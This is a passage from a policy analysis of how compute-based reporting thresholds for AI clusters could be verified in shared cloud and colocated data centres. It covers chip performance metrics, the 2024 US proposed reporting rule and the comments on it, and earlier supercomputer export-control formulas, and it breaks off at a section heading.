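# Verifying compute-based reporting thresholds for shared cloud and colocated data-centre clusters

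## What a compute threshold measures and who holds the evidence

A compute threshold is a legal limit stated as an amount of computing. Whoever passes it takes on a duty, usually to report to a government or to get a licence. Lawmakers like this trigger because the most capable AI systems need enormous amounts of computing, and because that computing is done by physical objects called accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built to do the arithmetic of AI. Companies buy them by the thousand and wire them together into clusters, sets of machines that work as one computer. Chips are much easier to regulate than algorithms because they have serial numbers, draw power and have to be bought.

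Counting chips is fairly simple when one company owns the building, the hardware and the workload, but often no single company owns all three. AI developers frequently rent their computing because data centres cost so much up front (Heim, Fist and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024). The firm that rents out the chips may itself be a tenant under an arrangement called colocation, in which it rents space, power and cooling in someone else's building and installs its own machines there.

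The data centre in this example is invented, but its arrangement is ordinary. A landlord owns the building. One suite holds 60,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip from the American company NVIDIA. They belong to a cloud provider, a firm that rents out computing over a network, and it rents 20,000 of them to a single tenant. Another company keeps 45,000 H100s of its own in the next suite. If a law required anyone with a cluster above a certain size to report it, would anyone here have to report? And if none of them did, how would an official find out whether they were right not to?

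### One chip, several peaks

The usual yardstick for the size of a cluster is its peak throughput: the most arithmetic operations per second that the hardware could do in theory. For a set of identical chips this takes one multiplication:

peak throughput = number of chips × peak operations per second of one chip

An operation here is a single addition or multiplication. No real job reaches peak throughput, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The share of the peak that a job reaches is its utilisation. A limit on peak throughput ignores utilisation. This is reasonable because the peak is a property of the hardware, so an official can calculate it from a chip count and a data sheet without inspecting any job.

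Unfortunately, the same chip has more than one peak speed, because AI chips let the programmer choose how many bits to store each number in. An 8-bit number is less precise than a 16-bit one, but it takes up half the memory, needs less circuitry to multiply, and is precise enough for much AI work. In its white paper on the H100's design, NVIDIA gives the 8-bit format twice the throughput of the 16-bit one. The H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits.

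NVIDIA's specifications list no 4-bit mode for the H100, but if halving the format again to 4 bits doubled the speed again, an H100-class chip would reach about 3,958 trillion operations per second. A threshold written as a number of operations per second, with no format specified, gets easier to cross each time chip designers add a shorter format, even if the rest of the chip stays the same.

Sparsity also affects a chip's peak throughput. Developers can set many of a neural network's weights to zero without doing it much harm, and the H100 can skip these zeros if they fall in a regular pattern. This doubles the speed of its matrix arithmetic, according to NVIDIA's description of the architecture, but only for networks pruned to fit the pattern. Dense throughput is the peak without this gain.

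The distinction matters because manufacturers lead with the sparse figure. NVIDIA's H100 product page lists 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) at 16 bits and 3,958 at 8 bits, both marked with an asterisk that means "with sparsity" in the NVIDIA data sheet. Halving these numbers gives dense figures of 989.5 and 1,979. Lockwood's online notes on supercomputer hardware confirm this, listing dense peaks of 989.4 and 1,978.9.

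A compliance officer filling in a form could easily copy the wrong figure. The number 1,979 is both the H100's 16-bit peak with sparsity and its 8-bit peak without sparsity. The number 989 is on the product page, but it is listed for another format, TF32, and also includes sparsity. Copying from the wrong row would produce a figure that is off by a factor of two but still matches an official NVIDIA document.

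For the building, the totals in operations per second come out as follows.

| Chips counted | 16-bit, dense | 8-bit, dense | 8-bit, with sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant's 20,000 | 1.98 × 10^19 | 3.96 × 10^19 | 7.92 × 10^19 |
| The other company's 45,000 | 4.45 × 10^19 | 8.91 × 10^19 | 1.78 × 10^20 |
| The cloud provider's 60,000 | 5.94 × 10^19 | 1.19 × 10^20 | 2.37 × 10^20 |
| All 105,000 in the building | 1.04 × 10^20 | 2.08 × 10^20 | 4.16 × 10^20 |

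The same chips can fall above or below a threshold of 10^20 operations per second, the figure in a US reporting plan, depending on how operations are counted. At 16 bits, neither chip owner reaches the threshold, but the building as a whole exceeds it by about 4%. At 8 bits, the cloud provider exceeds it and the other owner does not. With sparsity, both exceed it.

The name "H100" covers more than one version of the chip. One of them, the H100 NVL, has a dense 16-bit peak of about 835 trillion operations per second. If all 105,000 chips were NVLs, the building's total would be 8.8 × 10^19 operations per second, and the only total that exceeded the threshold at 16 bits would fall below it.

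A law can settle the format question by picking a convention, but existing conventions differ. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of large clusters, multiplies the number of chips by the highest dense peak among the 32-, 16- and 8-bit formats, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on estimating the computing used to develop a model, gives an example that rates the H100 at 989, presumably because 16 bits has been the normal format for training. The same guidelines tell developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. Each choice is sensible for its purpose, but an official who used the first convention for one company and the second for another would get figures that differ by a factor of two for identical hardware.

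### Total processing performance

US export officials have a neater way round the format problem. They score each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), a relative of the formulas that they once applied to supercomputers. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025); the Bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. It reads:

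TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), a step that AI chips repeat over and over. Data sheets conventionally count it as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which is why the formula includes a 2. So 2 × MacTOPS is the familiar teraFLOPS figure, and the score is that figure times the number of bits. If the inputs to the multiplication have different bit lengths, the longer one counts.

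The H100 has the same TPP at 8 bits (1,979 × 8 = 15,832) as at 16 bits (989.5 × 16 = 15,832), because halving the bit length doubles the speed. The cloud provider's 60,000 chips total about 950 million TPP in either format, the neighbour's 45,000 about 712 million, and the tenant's 20,000 about 317 million.

The Bureau also resolved most of the ambiguities in the data sheet. Exporters must use the dense figure for a chip that handles both sparse and dense arithmetic. They must take the highest peak that the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure, and where number formats give different scores, the highest score counts. A chip falls into the Bureau's strictest category at a score of 4,800, whatever its size. NVIDIA gives the H100 a 64-bit matrix peak of 67 teraFLOPS, for a score of only 4,288, so an exporter free to choose the format could have argued that the H100 fell short.

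TPP is still a convention, and multiplying by bit length cancels the speed gain from shorter formats only if halving the format exactly doubles the speed. A designer who made 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit would get a higher score from the 4-bit mode. The larger gap is that TPP, like peak throughput, is a sum over chips that leaves out the network between them. Sixty thousand H100s still in their crates score the same 950 million as 60,000 in a working cluster. This hardly matters for an export control on single chips, but it is most of the problem for a law about clusters.

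### A rate and a total

The thresholds discussed so far are capacity thresholds, which limit the peak throughput that someone holds or can use. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips, which is now in force, sets one at 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Training-compute thresholds apply instead to the total number of operations used to train one model, however long the training took.

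The best-known AI laws use the second kind. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. California's law sets the threshold at 10^26, the National Law Review reports. New York's law, in *Section 1420* of the state's business law, and the Illinois act, as described by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, use the same figure. The New York law and most of the Illinois act take effect on 1 January 2027.

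One kind of limit is a rate and the other is a total, though they are easy to confuse because both are expressed as very large numbers of operations. Calculating the total from the rate requires more than facts about the hardware. In its guidelines, the European Commission multiplies the number of chips by their peak rate, the seconds of use and the utilisation. Suppose the tenant trains at 16 bits and achieves 50% of peak, as the Commission assumes in its own examples. Its 20,000 chips would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 operations in just under 12 days and the American threshold of 10^26 in about 117 days. All 60,000 chips would pass the American threshold in 39 days. A truthful report that the tenant has 20,000 H100s therefore doesn't show whether it has trained a model above either threshold, since it may have spent the year running a finished model for customers and trained nothing.

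A model's training compute doesn't determine the capacity of the cluster that trained it, either. One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s to train, or about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. That could have been 370 chips for 1,000 hours or 3,700 chips for 100 hours, a tenfold difference in capacity.

Verification is also difficult because not every operation counts towards the threshold, a problem that even perfect records of chip use would not solve. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer includes the computing used to make private synthetic training data, even for samples it discarded, but may leave out evaluations of the model and exploratory experiments that its staff learned from. Of two jobs run on the same chips in the same week, one can count and the other not, and only the developer knows which one counts. New York's definition adds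 the computing used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. These stages may have taken place in different buildings or on chips with different owners.

The developer is therefore the obvious party to question under a training-compute law, because it has all the facts, though it may lie about them. When several firms share the hardware, there is no obvious party to question under a capacity law.

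### Who can see what

In January 2025 the US government issued a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, which the next administration declined to enforce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) acknowledges that different parties may own the data centre, guard it, own the chips, manage their digital security and have access to the computing. The Bureau required the chip owner to apply for approval. An owner who could not certify everything had to name the other parties, and might have to get written assurances from them. This is a reasonable way to run an application, but it shows that the Bureau did not expect every applicant to be able to vouch for the whole site.

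For checking a threshold, four roles matter.

The landlord knows how much power each suite draws and has the floor plan. It also knows about the cross-connects, the cables that link one customer's equipment to another's or to an outside network. This evidence is useful, and the landlord has little stake in how anyone counts the chips, but it is limited. At NVIDIA's maximum of 700 watts each, the cloud provider's 60,000 H100s would draw 42 megawatts, excluding the rest of the servers and the cooling. But 120,000 of the NVL version, set to 350 watts each, would draw the same 42 megawatts and have about two thirds more peak throughput. Nobody could tell from the meter alone which of the two was in the suite. A cross-connect between the two suites would be worth asking about, though the landlord may know only that the cable is there, not what the machines on either end use it for.

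The chip owner has the purchase records and serial numbers, which are the best evidence of how many chips exist and of what kind. The government already receives some of this evidence, because the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a purchase order and the total aggregated TPP of each item with a licence application for advanced AI chips. Purchase records don't show where the chips are today. An owner with suites in five cities has one set of these records, so someone would have to match the serial numbers to racks to learn how many chips are in each building and how many of those are switched on.

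The cloud provider, which in the example also owns the chips, has another set of records showing which customer has which machines, for how long and at what price, and how the network connects the machines. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider could probably use billing information and basic technical data on hardware use to work out whether a job is large-scale training and how much computing it has consumed. The provider can't establish finer details, such as what data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

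The tenant, the last of the four parties, knows the most about the computing because it knows what the job is. It can tell whether its 20,000 chips are training one model or serving a hundred products, and whether it has rented another 20,000 from a different provider across town, which no one else in the building would have reason to know. It also has the most to lose from an honest answer. Heim and colleagues observe that governments depend heavily on self-reporting by AI companies, and that the incentive to obscure the results is growing. The landlord has the least reason to distort the truth, but it also knows the least about the computing.

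One firm can fill several of these roles. The neighbour with 45,000 chips may well use them all itself. There would then be no rental contract or bill, and a verification scheme based on billing records would detect nothing in the second suite. Heim and colleagues raise a similar concern, insisting that an AI company should not escape oversight by treating its use of its own data centres as an internal matter.

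### Three questions for a verifier

To check a capacity threshold in this building, an official must establish the number and type of chips, which is the easiest part of the task. This requires the owner's serial numbers, someone to inspect the racks, and a rule on which number formats and sparsity assumptions to use when calculating capacity. The official can also use the landlord's power readings to detect a grossly false declaration.

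The official then has to decide which chips belong together. The cloud provider's 60,000 chips might share one fabric, the fast network that lets accelerators work on a single job, or they might sit on three separate fabrics of 20,000. At 8-bit precision, the first layout exceeds 10^20 operations per second, while no cluster in the second comes close. Each law defines the boundary of a cluster differently. Epoch AI's database treats a cluster as chips on one continuous campus, a test that by itself would not separate the two suites. Deciding whether the suites form one cluster or two requires the network layout, and the cloud provider and its neighbour each have only their own half of it.

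Finally, the official has to know which party's total the chips count toward. The tenant can use 20,000 H100s, which the cloud provider owns and the landlord houses. If the law applies to anyone who owns, houses or can use a cluster, the four parties could file honest reports of 105,000, 60,000, 45,000 and 20,000 chips, and an official who added them up would count 230,000 in a building that holds 105,000. If the law doesn't specify who must report, each party can believe in good faith that the duty falls on one of the others.

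## The US plan to make owners of large clusters report

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of information. Companies developing the most powerful AI models would have to describe their training, their security and the results of their safety tests. Separately, anyone with a large enough cluster would have to disclose its existence, location and computing power. This second requirement applied whatever the cluster was used for, so a firm that had never trained a model could still have to report.

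The order set default thresholds and required the Commerce Department to replace them with its own. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed replacements on 11 September 2024 in the Federal Register, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). A proposed rule is not binding until the agency has taken public comments and issued a final version.

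### Two definitions of a cluster

Both texts put the limit at 10^20 operations per second, but they don't cover the same clusters.

| | Executive order, 2023 | Proposed rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | "physically co-located in a single datacenter" | No condition |
| Connection | "transitively connected by data center networking" | The same words |
| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Greater than 300 Gbit/s |
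| Capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Purpose | "for training AI" | "for AI training" |
| Sparsity | No rule | "without sparsity" |
| One multiply-accumulate | No rule | Two operations |
| Bit length | No rule | No rule |

Gbit/s stands for gigabits (billions of bits) per second. The 300 figure appears in both the Bureau's explanation and the draft regulation, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) noted the increase at the time. Neither the order nor the proposal specifies whether its figure applies to a single port or to all of a machine's ports together. Network ports commonly run at 100, 200 or 400 Gbit/s, so if the figures apply to a single port, the order already left out machines joined at 100, and the proposal would also have left out those joined at 200.

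The higher speed narrows the definition, but dropping the co-location phrase widens it. Suppose a company has 30,000 H100s in each of two buildings. Under the order, it had two clusters, each well below the limit even in 8-bit arithmetic. Under the proposal, a fast enough link between the buildings could make them one cluster of 60,000, which is above the limit at 8 bits. This is uncertain because the draft regulation still required "data center networking", and a lawyer might argue that a fibre line between two towns doesn't qualify. In its summary of the definition a few pages earlier, however, the Bureau wrote only "networking". The Bureau gave no reason for dropping the co-location phrase, so it's hard to tell whether it meant to include clusters that span several sites.

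"Transitively connected" means that two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast links runs between them, even if no cable joins them directly. Taken literally, this means a single 400 Gbit/s cable between the two suites in the example would turn all 105,000 chips into one cluster, although such a cable carries only about as much traffic as the port that typically serves one H100. Neither definition depends on whether the chips could usefully train a model together over that cable.

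### Which chips pass the limit

The proposal settled two accounting questions the order had left open. Companies were to use the dense figure and count a multiply-accumulate as two operations.

The Bureau left the bit length open, however. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits and about 50,500 at 8 bits. The order's wording didn't exclude sparsity, so under the order one could argue for as few as 25,300.

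Other words in the definition support different readings. "For AI training" suggests the format developers train in, which has usually been 16-bit, though some now train partly in 8-bit. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the highest figure available. The mention of integer operations does too, since the H100's integer mode for AI work is 8-bit. A cautious compliance lawyer would probably use the 8-bit peak, but a company that preferred not to report could defend the 16-bit figure without much trouble.

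In the example, that choice determines who has to file. At 8 bits, the cloud provider's 60,000 chips exceed the limit on their own (1.19 × 10^20) if they share one fabric, while the neighbour's 45,000 chips are below it.

At 16-bit precision, the two owners' chips exceed the threshold only when combined (1.04 × 10^20), so the building contains a reportable cluster only if fast links join the two suites. If they do, the cloud provider owns 57% of the cluster and its neighbour owns 43%. Only the landlord, which owns none of the chips, could claim to possess the whole cluster.

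### Who possesses a cluster

The order applied to those who "acquire, develop, or possess" a cluster, and the proposal applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. Neither text defines possession or explains what it means to develop a cluster, as opposed to a model. The Bureau defined "company", "AI model" and "training". It also defined "knowledge", by reference to the export rules, but did not use the word in the reporting duties. That omission matters in a shared building, because a cloud provider may not know whether a chain of cables connects its machines to a neighbour's.

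The cloud provider is the easy case, since it bought the chips, runs them and decides who may use them. The landlord houses the machines and controls the doors and the power supply, but it normally can't log in to the machines. It therefore has at least partial possession if the word means physical custody, but none if it means control over what the machines do. A landlord that fitted out a hall for one cluster might also have helped to "develop" it.

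The tenant, by contrast, may have exclusive use of 20,000 chips for a year without ever having physical custody of them. American courts generally treat both physical custody and the power to control something held elsewhere as possession, so the term rules out few of the companies involved. A long lease on whole machines looks more like possession than an hourly rental does, but the proposal set no dividing line between them.

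The Bureau's stated purpose favours including tenants. It wanted information from companies that "have the computing hardware necessary to develop" powerful models, and a company with a long lease effectively has that hardware. But the order's list of what to report fits owners better, because a tenant may not know which building its chips are in, let alone the cluster's total capacity.

Dorsey & Whitney (2024), another law firm, noticed part of this problem. If an American company let a foreign one use its cluster, the firm warned, the Bureau might have many questions about the user, and the cluster "may or may not be in the possession of the U.S. company". It suggested that companies might write clauses into their contracts to make sure that they could get the data they needed for their reports. That would help a cloud provider answer questions about its tenant, though the answers would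 only be as good as what the tenant told it. (The order also called for separate rules on the identity of foreign cloud customers.)

Whether renting counts as possession matters most when a tenant combines chips from several suppliers. Suppose the tenant in the example rents another 35,000 H100s from a different provider, in another data centre, and connects the two sets with a fast link. It can now use 55,000 chips, or 1.09 × 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits. The order would not have treated these chips as one cluster, because they were in two data centres. The proposal might have, but if renting isn't possession, the tenant would have had no duty to report the cluster, and each provider would have known only about its own part.

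A tenant could still have come under the proposal's other trigger, which covered any training run of more than 10^26 operations, whoever owned the chips. The tenant's original 20,000 H100s could exceed that threshold in about four months, so it would have had to give advance notice of such a run. The trigger would not have covered a tenant that used the same chips to serve customers or to train five smaller models.

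The proposal also left a gap over nationality. It covered American citizens and permanent residents, entities organised under American law (including their foreign branches), and "any person (individual) located in the United States". Because of the word "individual", the duty didn't clearly reach a foreign corporation that kept its own chips in an American building without setting up an American company. The law firm Winston & Strawn, in *Commerce Prepares For An AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* (2024), read the passage more broadly, as covering foreign entities located in the country too. The firm also pointed out that the proposal didn't mention American companies' subsidiaries, through which many of these companies presumably hold their data centres abroad.

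### What a company had to file

Before the proposal, as Winston & Strawn explain, the Bureau's industrial survey rules required a company to report only if the Bureau had sent it a survey. The Bureau sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That month the White House announced that Commerce was already making companies report on powerful models and large clusters, and Mayer Brown concluded that it was referring to this survey. But the Bureau describes the recipients as companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, powerful models. A landlord or cloud provider with no model of its own doesn't fit that description.

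The proposal would have replaced this with a standing duty, which makes the vagueness about possession more serious. An agency chooses who has to answer a survey, but under a standing duty each company decides for itself whether it is covered, and the agency may never hear from those that decide they aren't.

A covered company would have emailed the Bureau by the 15th of April, July, October and January, listing any reportable activity it was engaged in or planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. It would have had 14 days to fix incomplete answers and seven days to explain unclear ones. A company that had filed once and then had nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

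The Bureau's list of question topics didn't include clusters, although the order had specifically asked for the existence, location and total computing power of each one. The topics were the training of models, the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), the results of safety tests, and other matters of safety or national security. The list was open-ended, so the Bureau could have added questions about clusters, but a cloud provider reading the proposal couldn't have told what it would have to disclose about its hardware.

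A company would also have had trouble telling when its duty to report ended. The order used the word "possess", which describes a continuing state, but the proposal used "coming into possession", which happens once. Under a strict reading of the proposal, a company that had owned the same 60,000 chips for years before the rule took effect would have had nothing to report. But in its explanation, the Bureau referred to companies that "possess" clusters and expected them to keep filing for as long as they met the requirements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked whether a company had to report the same cluster again each quarter. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) proposed letting a company just confirm that a cluster it had already reported was still running.

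The Bureau would have checked reports for completeness and asked about anything confusing, but no step would have tested whether the answers were true. The proposal cites the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about industries important to national defence. The act allows the government to take sworn testimony and to inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". An official could therefore have gone to the suite and counted the racks, but the proposed procedure didn't provide for such visits or for comparing one company's report with another's. The landlord could have confirmed how much power the suite drew, and NVIDIA could have confirmed how many chips it had sold to the owner, but neither had a duty to report on its customers.

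According to Winston & Strawn, wilfully failing to answer a survey carried a maximum fine of $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The firm was unsure whether the proposal had "significant bite". The fine is trivial next to the cost of 50,000 accelerators, though the prison term might have worried executives more.

### A chip registry and other requests

Some of the public comments, due by 11 October 2024, asked the Bureau to go much further. The most ambitious hardware proposal came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its comment, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), proposed a registry of every large cluster in the United States, down to the individual chips. Chip makers would report large sales and identify the buyers. Buyers would report large purchases and resales, data centres would report the type and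 number of chips they held, and AI developers would report which hardware they had used for training.

This would have let the Bureau compare sellers' reports with owners' registrations. If NVIDIA reported selling 60,000 H100s to the cloud provider and the provider registered only 40,000, an official would know to ask about the other 20,000. Chaudhry called this a first cross-check and wanted to add a second later, using security features on the chips that could confirm roughly where they were.

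The registry would still have been hard to apply to the example building. Chaudhry acknowledged that the companies that train AI systems often don't own the chips, but in his comment he treats "data centers" and "cloud providers" as synonyms. In a colocated building they are different companies, so the registry would have needed a rule for which one registers the chips. Chaudhry also wanted to keep the order's definition of a cluster, including its single-data-centre and 100 Gbit/s criteria. That definition avoids arguments about long-distance links, but it lets a company stay off the registry by splitting its chips between two buildings, and it does not specify the bit length.

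The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, noticed that clusters were missing from the list of question topics and asked the Bureau to add them. It suggested asking for an inventory of the chips in each cluster, the specifications of the network connecting them, total power use, and any hardware sold or scrapped in the previous six months. It also wanted information about large customers, including those below the reporting threshold, since a customer that stays just under the threshold may be trying to avoid it. MIRI also proposed asking owners how each cluster's time was split between training and running finished models, and acknowledged that this would require cloud providers to know what their customers were doing.

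These questions would have covered most of what a verifier needs, but the company under scrutiny would still have supplied the answers. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggested a voluntary channel through which companies' staff and third parties could also report. In a shared building, third parties might include the landlord's technicians.

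### Burden, secrecy and the choice of measure

The industry groups mostly objected to the workload. The Bureau had estimated that between zero and 15 companies passed its thresholds and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. CCIA, the Chamber of Commerce and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) all divided the hours by 15 companies, got about 333 hours each, and called that too low. This is the lowest average that the Bureau's figures allow, because fewer companies would each have a larger share of the hours, but the Chamber described it as the maximum. The Chamber wanted annual reports, while the other two would have accepted semi-annual ones.

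The Chamber's list of the staff who would have to contribute includes those who manage computing infrastructure, those who build and test models, lawyers, and the business teams that forecast how much computing customers will need. A cloud provider's six-month plan for its clusters depends on those forecasts, so some of what it reported would have been guesswork. But most of the work seems to come from the questions about models. An owner presumably already has a count of its own chips, so a rule that covered only clusters would have been much cheaper to comply with.

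MIRI thought quarterly reports were about right. It also suggested that a company should have to notify the Bureau within about a week if, between reports, it decided to train a model above the threshold. IAPS also asked for reports outside the quarterly schedule.

The two sides were fairly close on secrecy. The Bureau had promised to treat everything it received as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids disclosure unless the president determines that withholding the information would harm national defence. All three industry groups also wanted the reports exempted from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. CCIA and SIIA objected to sending the reports by email, and SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately is of little use if an intruder gets into the inbox. MIRI agreed that the reports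 would be extremely sensitive and proposed several tiers of protection, but it insisted that sensitivity did not excuse "insufficient reporting or oversight". The industry's best points are about how to send and store the reports, and the Bureau could have addressed them with a secure website and an explicit exemption without collecting any less information.

Another objection was that the Bureau had picked the wrong measure. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argued that computing power is a poor guide to risk, because some models that take a lot of computing are harmless and some that take less may be dangerous. ITIF wanted thresholds based on performance. MIRI conceded that training compute is an imperfect measure but considered it the best available. ITIF has a point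 about models, but its alternative doesn't work for clusters. The plan was partly meant to find clusters before anyone had trained a model on them, when there is no performance to test.

CCIA and SIIA accepted computing as the measure and asked for a consistent way to count it. Both recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Those principles deal with the total computing used to train a model, so the cloud provider couldn't have used them to decide whether to rate its chips at 16 bits or at 8. None of the three industry groups asked about that choice, or about who possesses a cluster that one company owns and another rents.

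### After the order

As far as the public record shows, the Bureau never had to answer. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and the entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, now lists the order as defunct. The revocation removed the instruction to collect information on clusters but did not repeal the Defense Production Act, so the Bureau could have continued with the rule under that law if the new administration had wanted it.

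In September 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduced the Commerce Department's list of planned regulations, which still included the cluster proposal at the "Final Rule Stage". This is weak evidence that anyone intended to finish the rule, because the list put a rule on ending certain trade investigations at the same stage, and the department had withdrawn that rule by 2026, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The firm's 2026 summary of the department's agenda doesn't mention the cluster rule, but this proves little because the summary covers only regulations that affect international trade.

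The Bureau does not appear to have ever issued a final version. The plan seems to have produced one confidential survey of AI developers and no continuing count of American clusters. The Bureau still learns about large numbers of chips through export licensing, but a company that buys H100s from an American seller and installs them in Virginia isn't exporting them, so it doesn't file a licence application.

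## Supercomputer export controls and their performance formulas

The US government had been regulating computers by their theoretical speed for more than 30 years when it proposed a reporting rule for AI clusters. It wanted to keep potential adversaries from getting the machines it used for work such as designing nuclear weapons and submarines. From August 1991 to April 2006, a company that wanted to export a fast computer to a country such as China or Russia had to calculate the computer's composite theoretical performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). If the CTP was above a set limit, the company needed a licence. In 2006 a simpler measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), replaced CTP.

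Under supercomputer export controls, officials had to decide how to rate a processor, which processors to add together, and how to check what companies told them. Reporting thresholds for domestic clusters raise much the same problems.

### From MTOPS to weighted teraflops

CTP counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap processors had begun to do in bulk for sound and video. It therefore overstated the scientific ability of ordinary machines by as much as a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). CTP arguably also understated the ability of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once and which the government considered the most important machines for military work. According to the bureau's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance*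 (2006), CTP was hard to calculate because it sometimes required proprietary details of a computer's design, and even then experts had difficulty agreeing on the answer.

Officials considered formulas that took account of the speed of a computer's memory or internal network, but these would have required even more proprietary data. In 2005 the United States and Japan instead proposed APP to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their controls on exports with both civilian and military uses. The members adopted it that December. The formula is:

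APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is the peak rate at which a processor adds and multiplies floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions of operations per second. W is a weight, 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. APP is measured in weighted teraflops (WT). The weights are rough estimates of how much of its peak each kind of machine achieved on real work, so APP, unlike the AI capacity thresholds, includes an assumption about utilisation.

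One of the guide's examples is a server with four processors. (It counts every core on a chip as a processor.) Each runs at 2.6 billion cycles per second and completes two 64-bit operations per cycle:

- peak rate of one processor: 2.6 billion × 2 = 5.2 billion operations per second, or 0.0052 teraflops
- APP of one processor: 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT
- APP of the server: 4 × 0.00156 = 0.00624 WT

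A single vector processor from the Japanese company NEC scores 0.0144 weighted teraflops (WT), more than twice as much as the whole server. In 2006 the limit for a complete computer was 0.75 WT, and exceeding it would have taken 53 of NEC's processors or 481 of the ordinary ones.

APP counts only arithmetic of 64 bits or more, which avoids arguments about number formats. This suited scientific computing but wouldn't suit AI, because developers train models with 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. The H100's 64-bit peak of 67 teraflops gives it about 20 WT at the non-vector weight, and its 16-bit and 8-bit performance adds nothing. An AI chip with no 64-bit arithmetic would score zero, however quickly it could train a model. TPP, the newer score for AI chips, counts the shorter formats.

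### Which processors to add together

Two notes in the APP rules set out which processors an exporter must combine. The exporter must combine processors that run simultaneously and share memory, if they were specially designed to perform better when combined. It must also combine separate units, each with its own memory, if they run simultaneously using specially designed hardware. But it must not combine processors connected by a local or wide area network, ordinary input/output connections, or a link implemented in software.

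The Bureau of Industry and Security turned these notes into a list of network brands and standards. It counted processors together if they were linked by a proprietary high-performance network, such as IBM's or SGI's, but not if they were linked by a common industry network such as Ethernet, InfiniBand or Myrinet. An Ethernet cluster therefore had the APP of its fastest server.

The guide rates 1,024 of the ordinary processors from the example at about 1.6 WT when they are connected by Cray's proprietary supercomputer network, which is more than twice the limit. The same number of processors in 256 four-processor servers on Ethernet rates 0.00624 WT, less than 1% of the limit, and the rating would be the same for a million processors. SGI sold a machine with up to 10,240 processors in 20 groups, with SGI's own network inside each group and InfiniBand or Ethernet between groups. The guide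 counts only one group of 512 processors, which gives 0.98 WT, whereas counting all 20 would have given almost 20 WT.

The rule was easy to apply, since an official could usually tell from a parts list which processors to count. But it depended on who had designed the network, not on how well the processors worked together. This would be a serious problem for AI, because most large AI clusters connect their servers by InfiniBand or Ethernet. If the cloud provider in the example building had its 60,000 H100s in servers of eight, the 2006 guide would give the whole cluster the same rating as one server, about 160 WT instead of 1.2 million. The 2023 executive order went nearly to the opposite extreme, since two clusters could count as one if a single fast cable connected them.

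The control lists also covered parts that a buyer might combine later. In about 2001, Category 4 of the US list, which covered computers, controlled "electronic assemblies" specially designed to be combined into a system above the performance limit, even if each assembly was below it when shipped. It exempted assemblies designed for a product line whose largest version stayed under the limit. Category 4 also controlled equipment specially designed to connect computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second, but not ordinary local network cards. The rule on assemblies remained in force after the change to the APP formula.

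"Specially designed" is the weak point here. A company that made circuit boards for a supercomputer fell under the rule, but one that made personal computers didn't, although a buyer could combine those as well. Exporters also rated a machine as it was when they shipped it. As GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains, a computer with four processor slots and one processor would probably have left without a licence, and the buyer could then have filled the other three slots with uncontrolled processors. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

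### How officials checked

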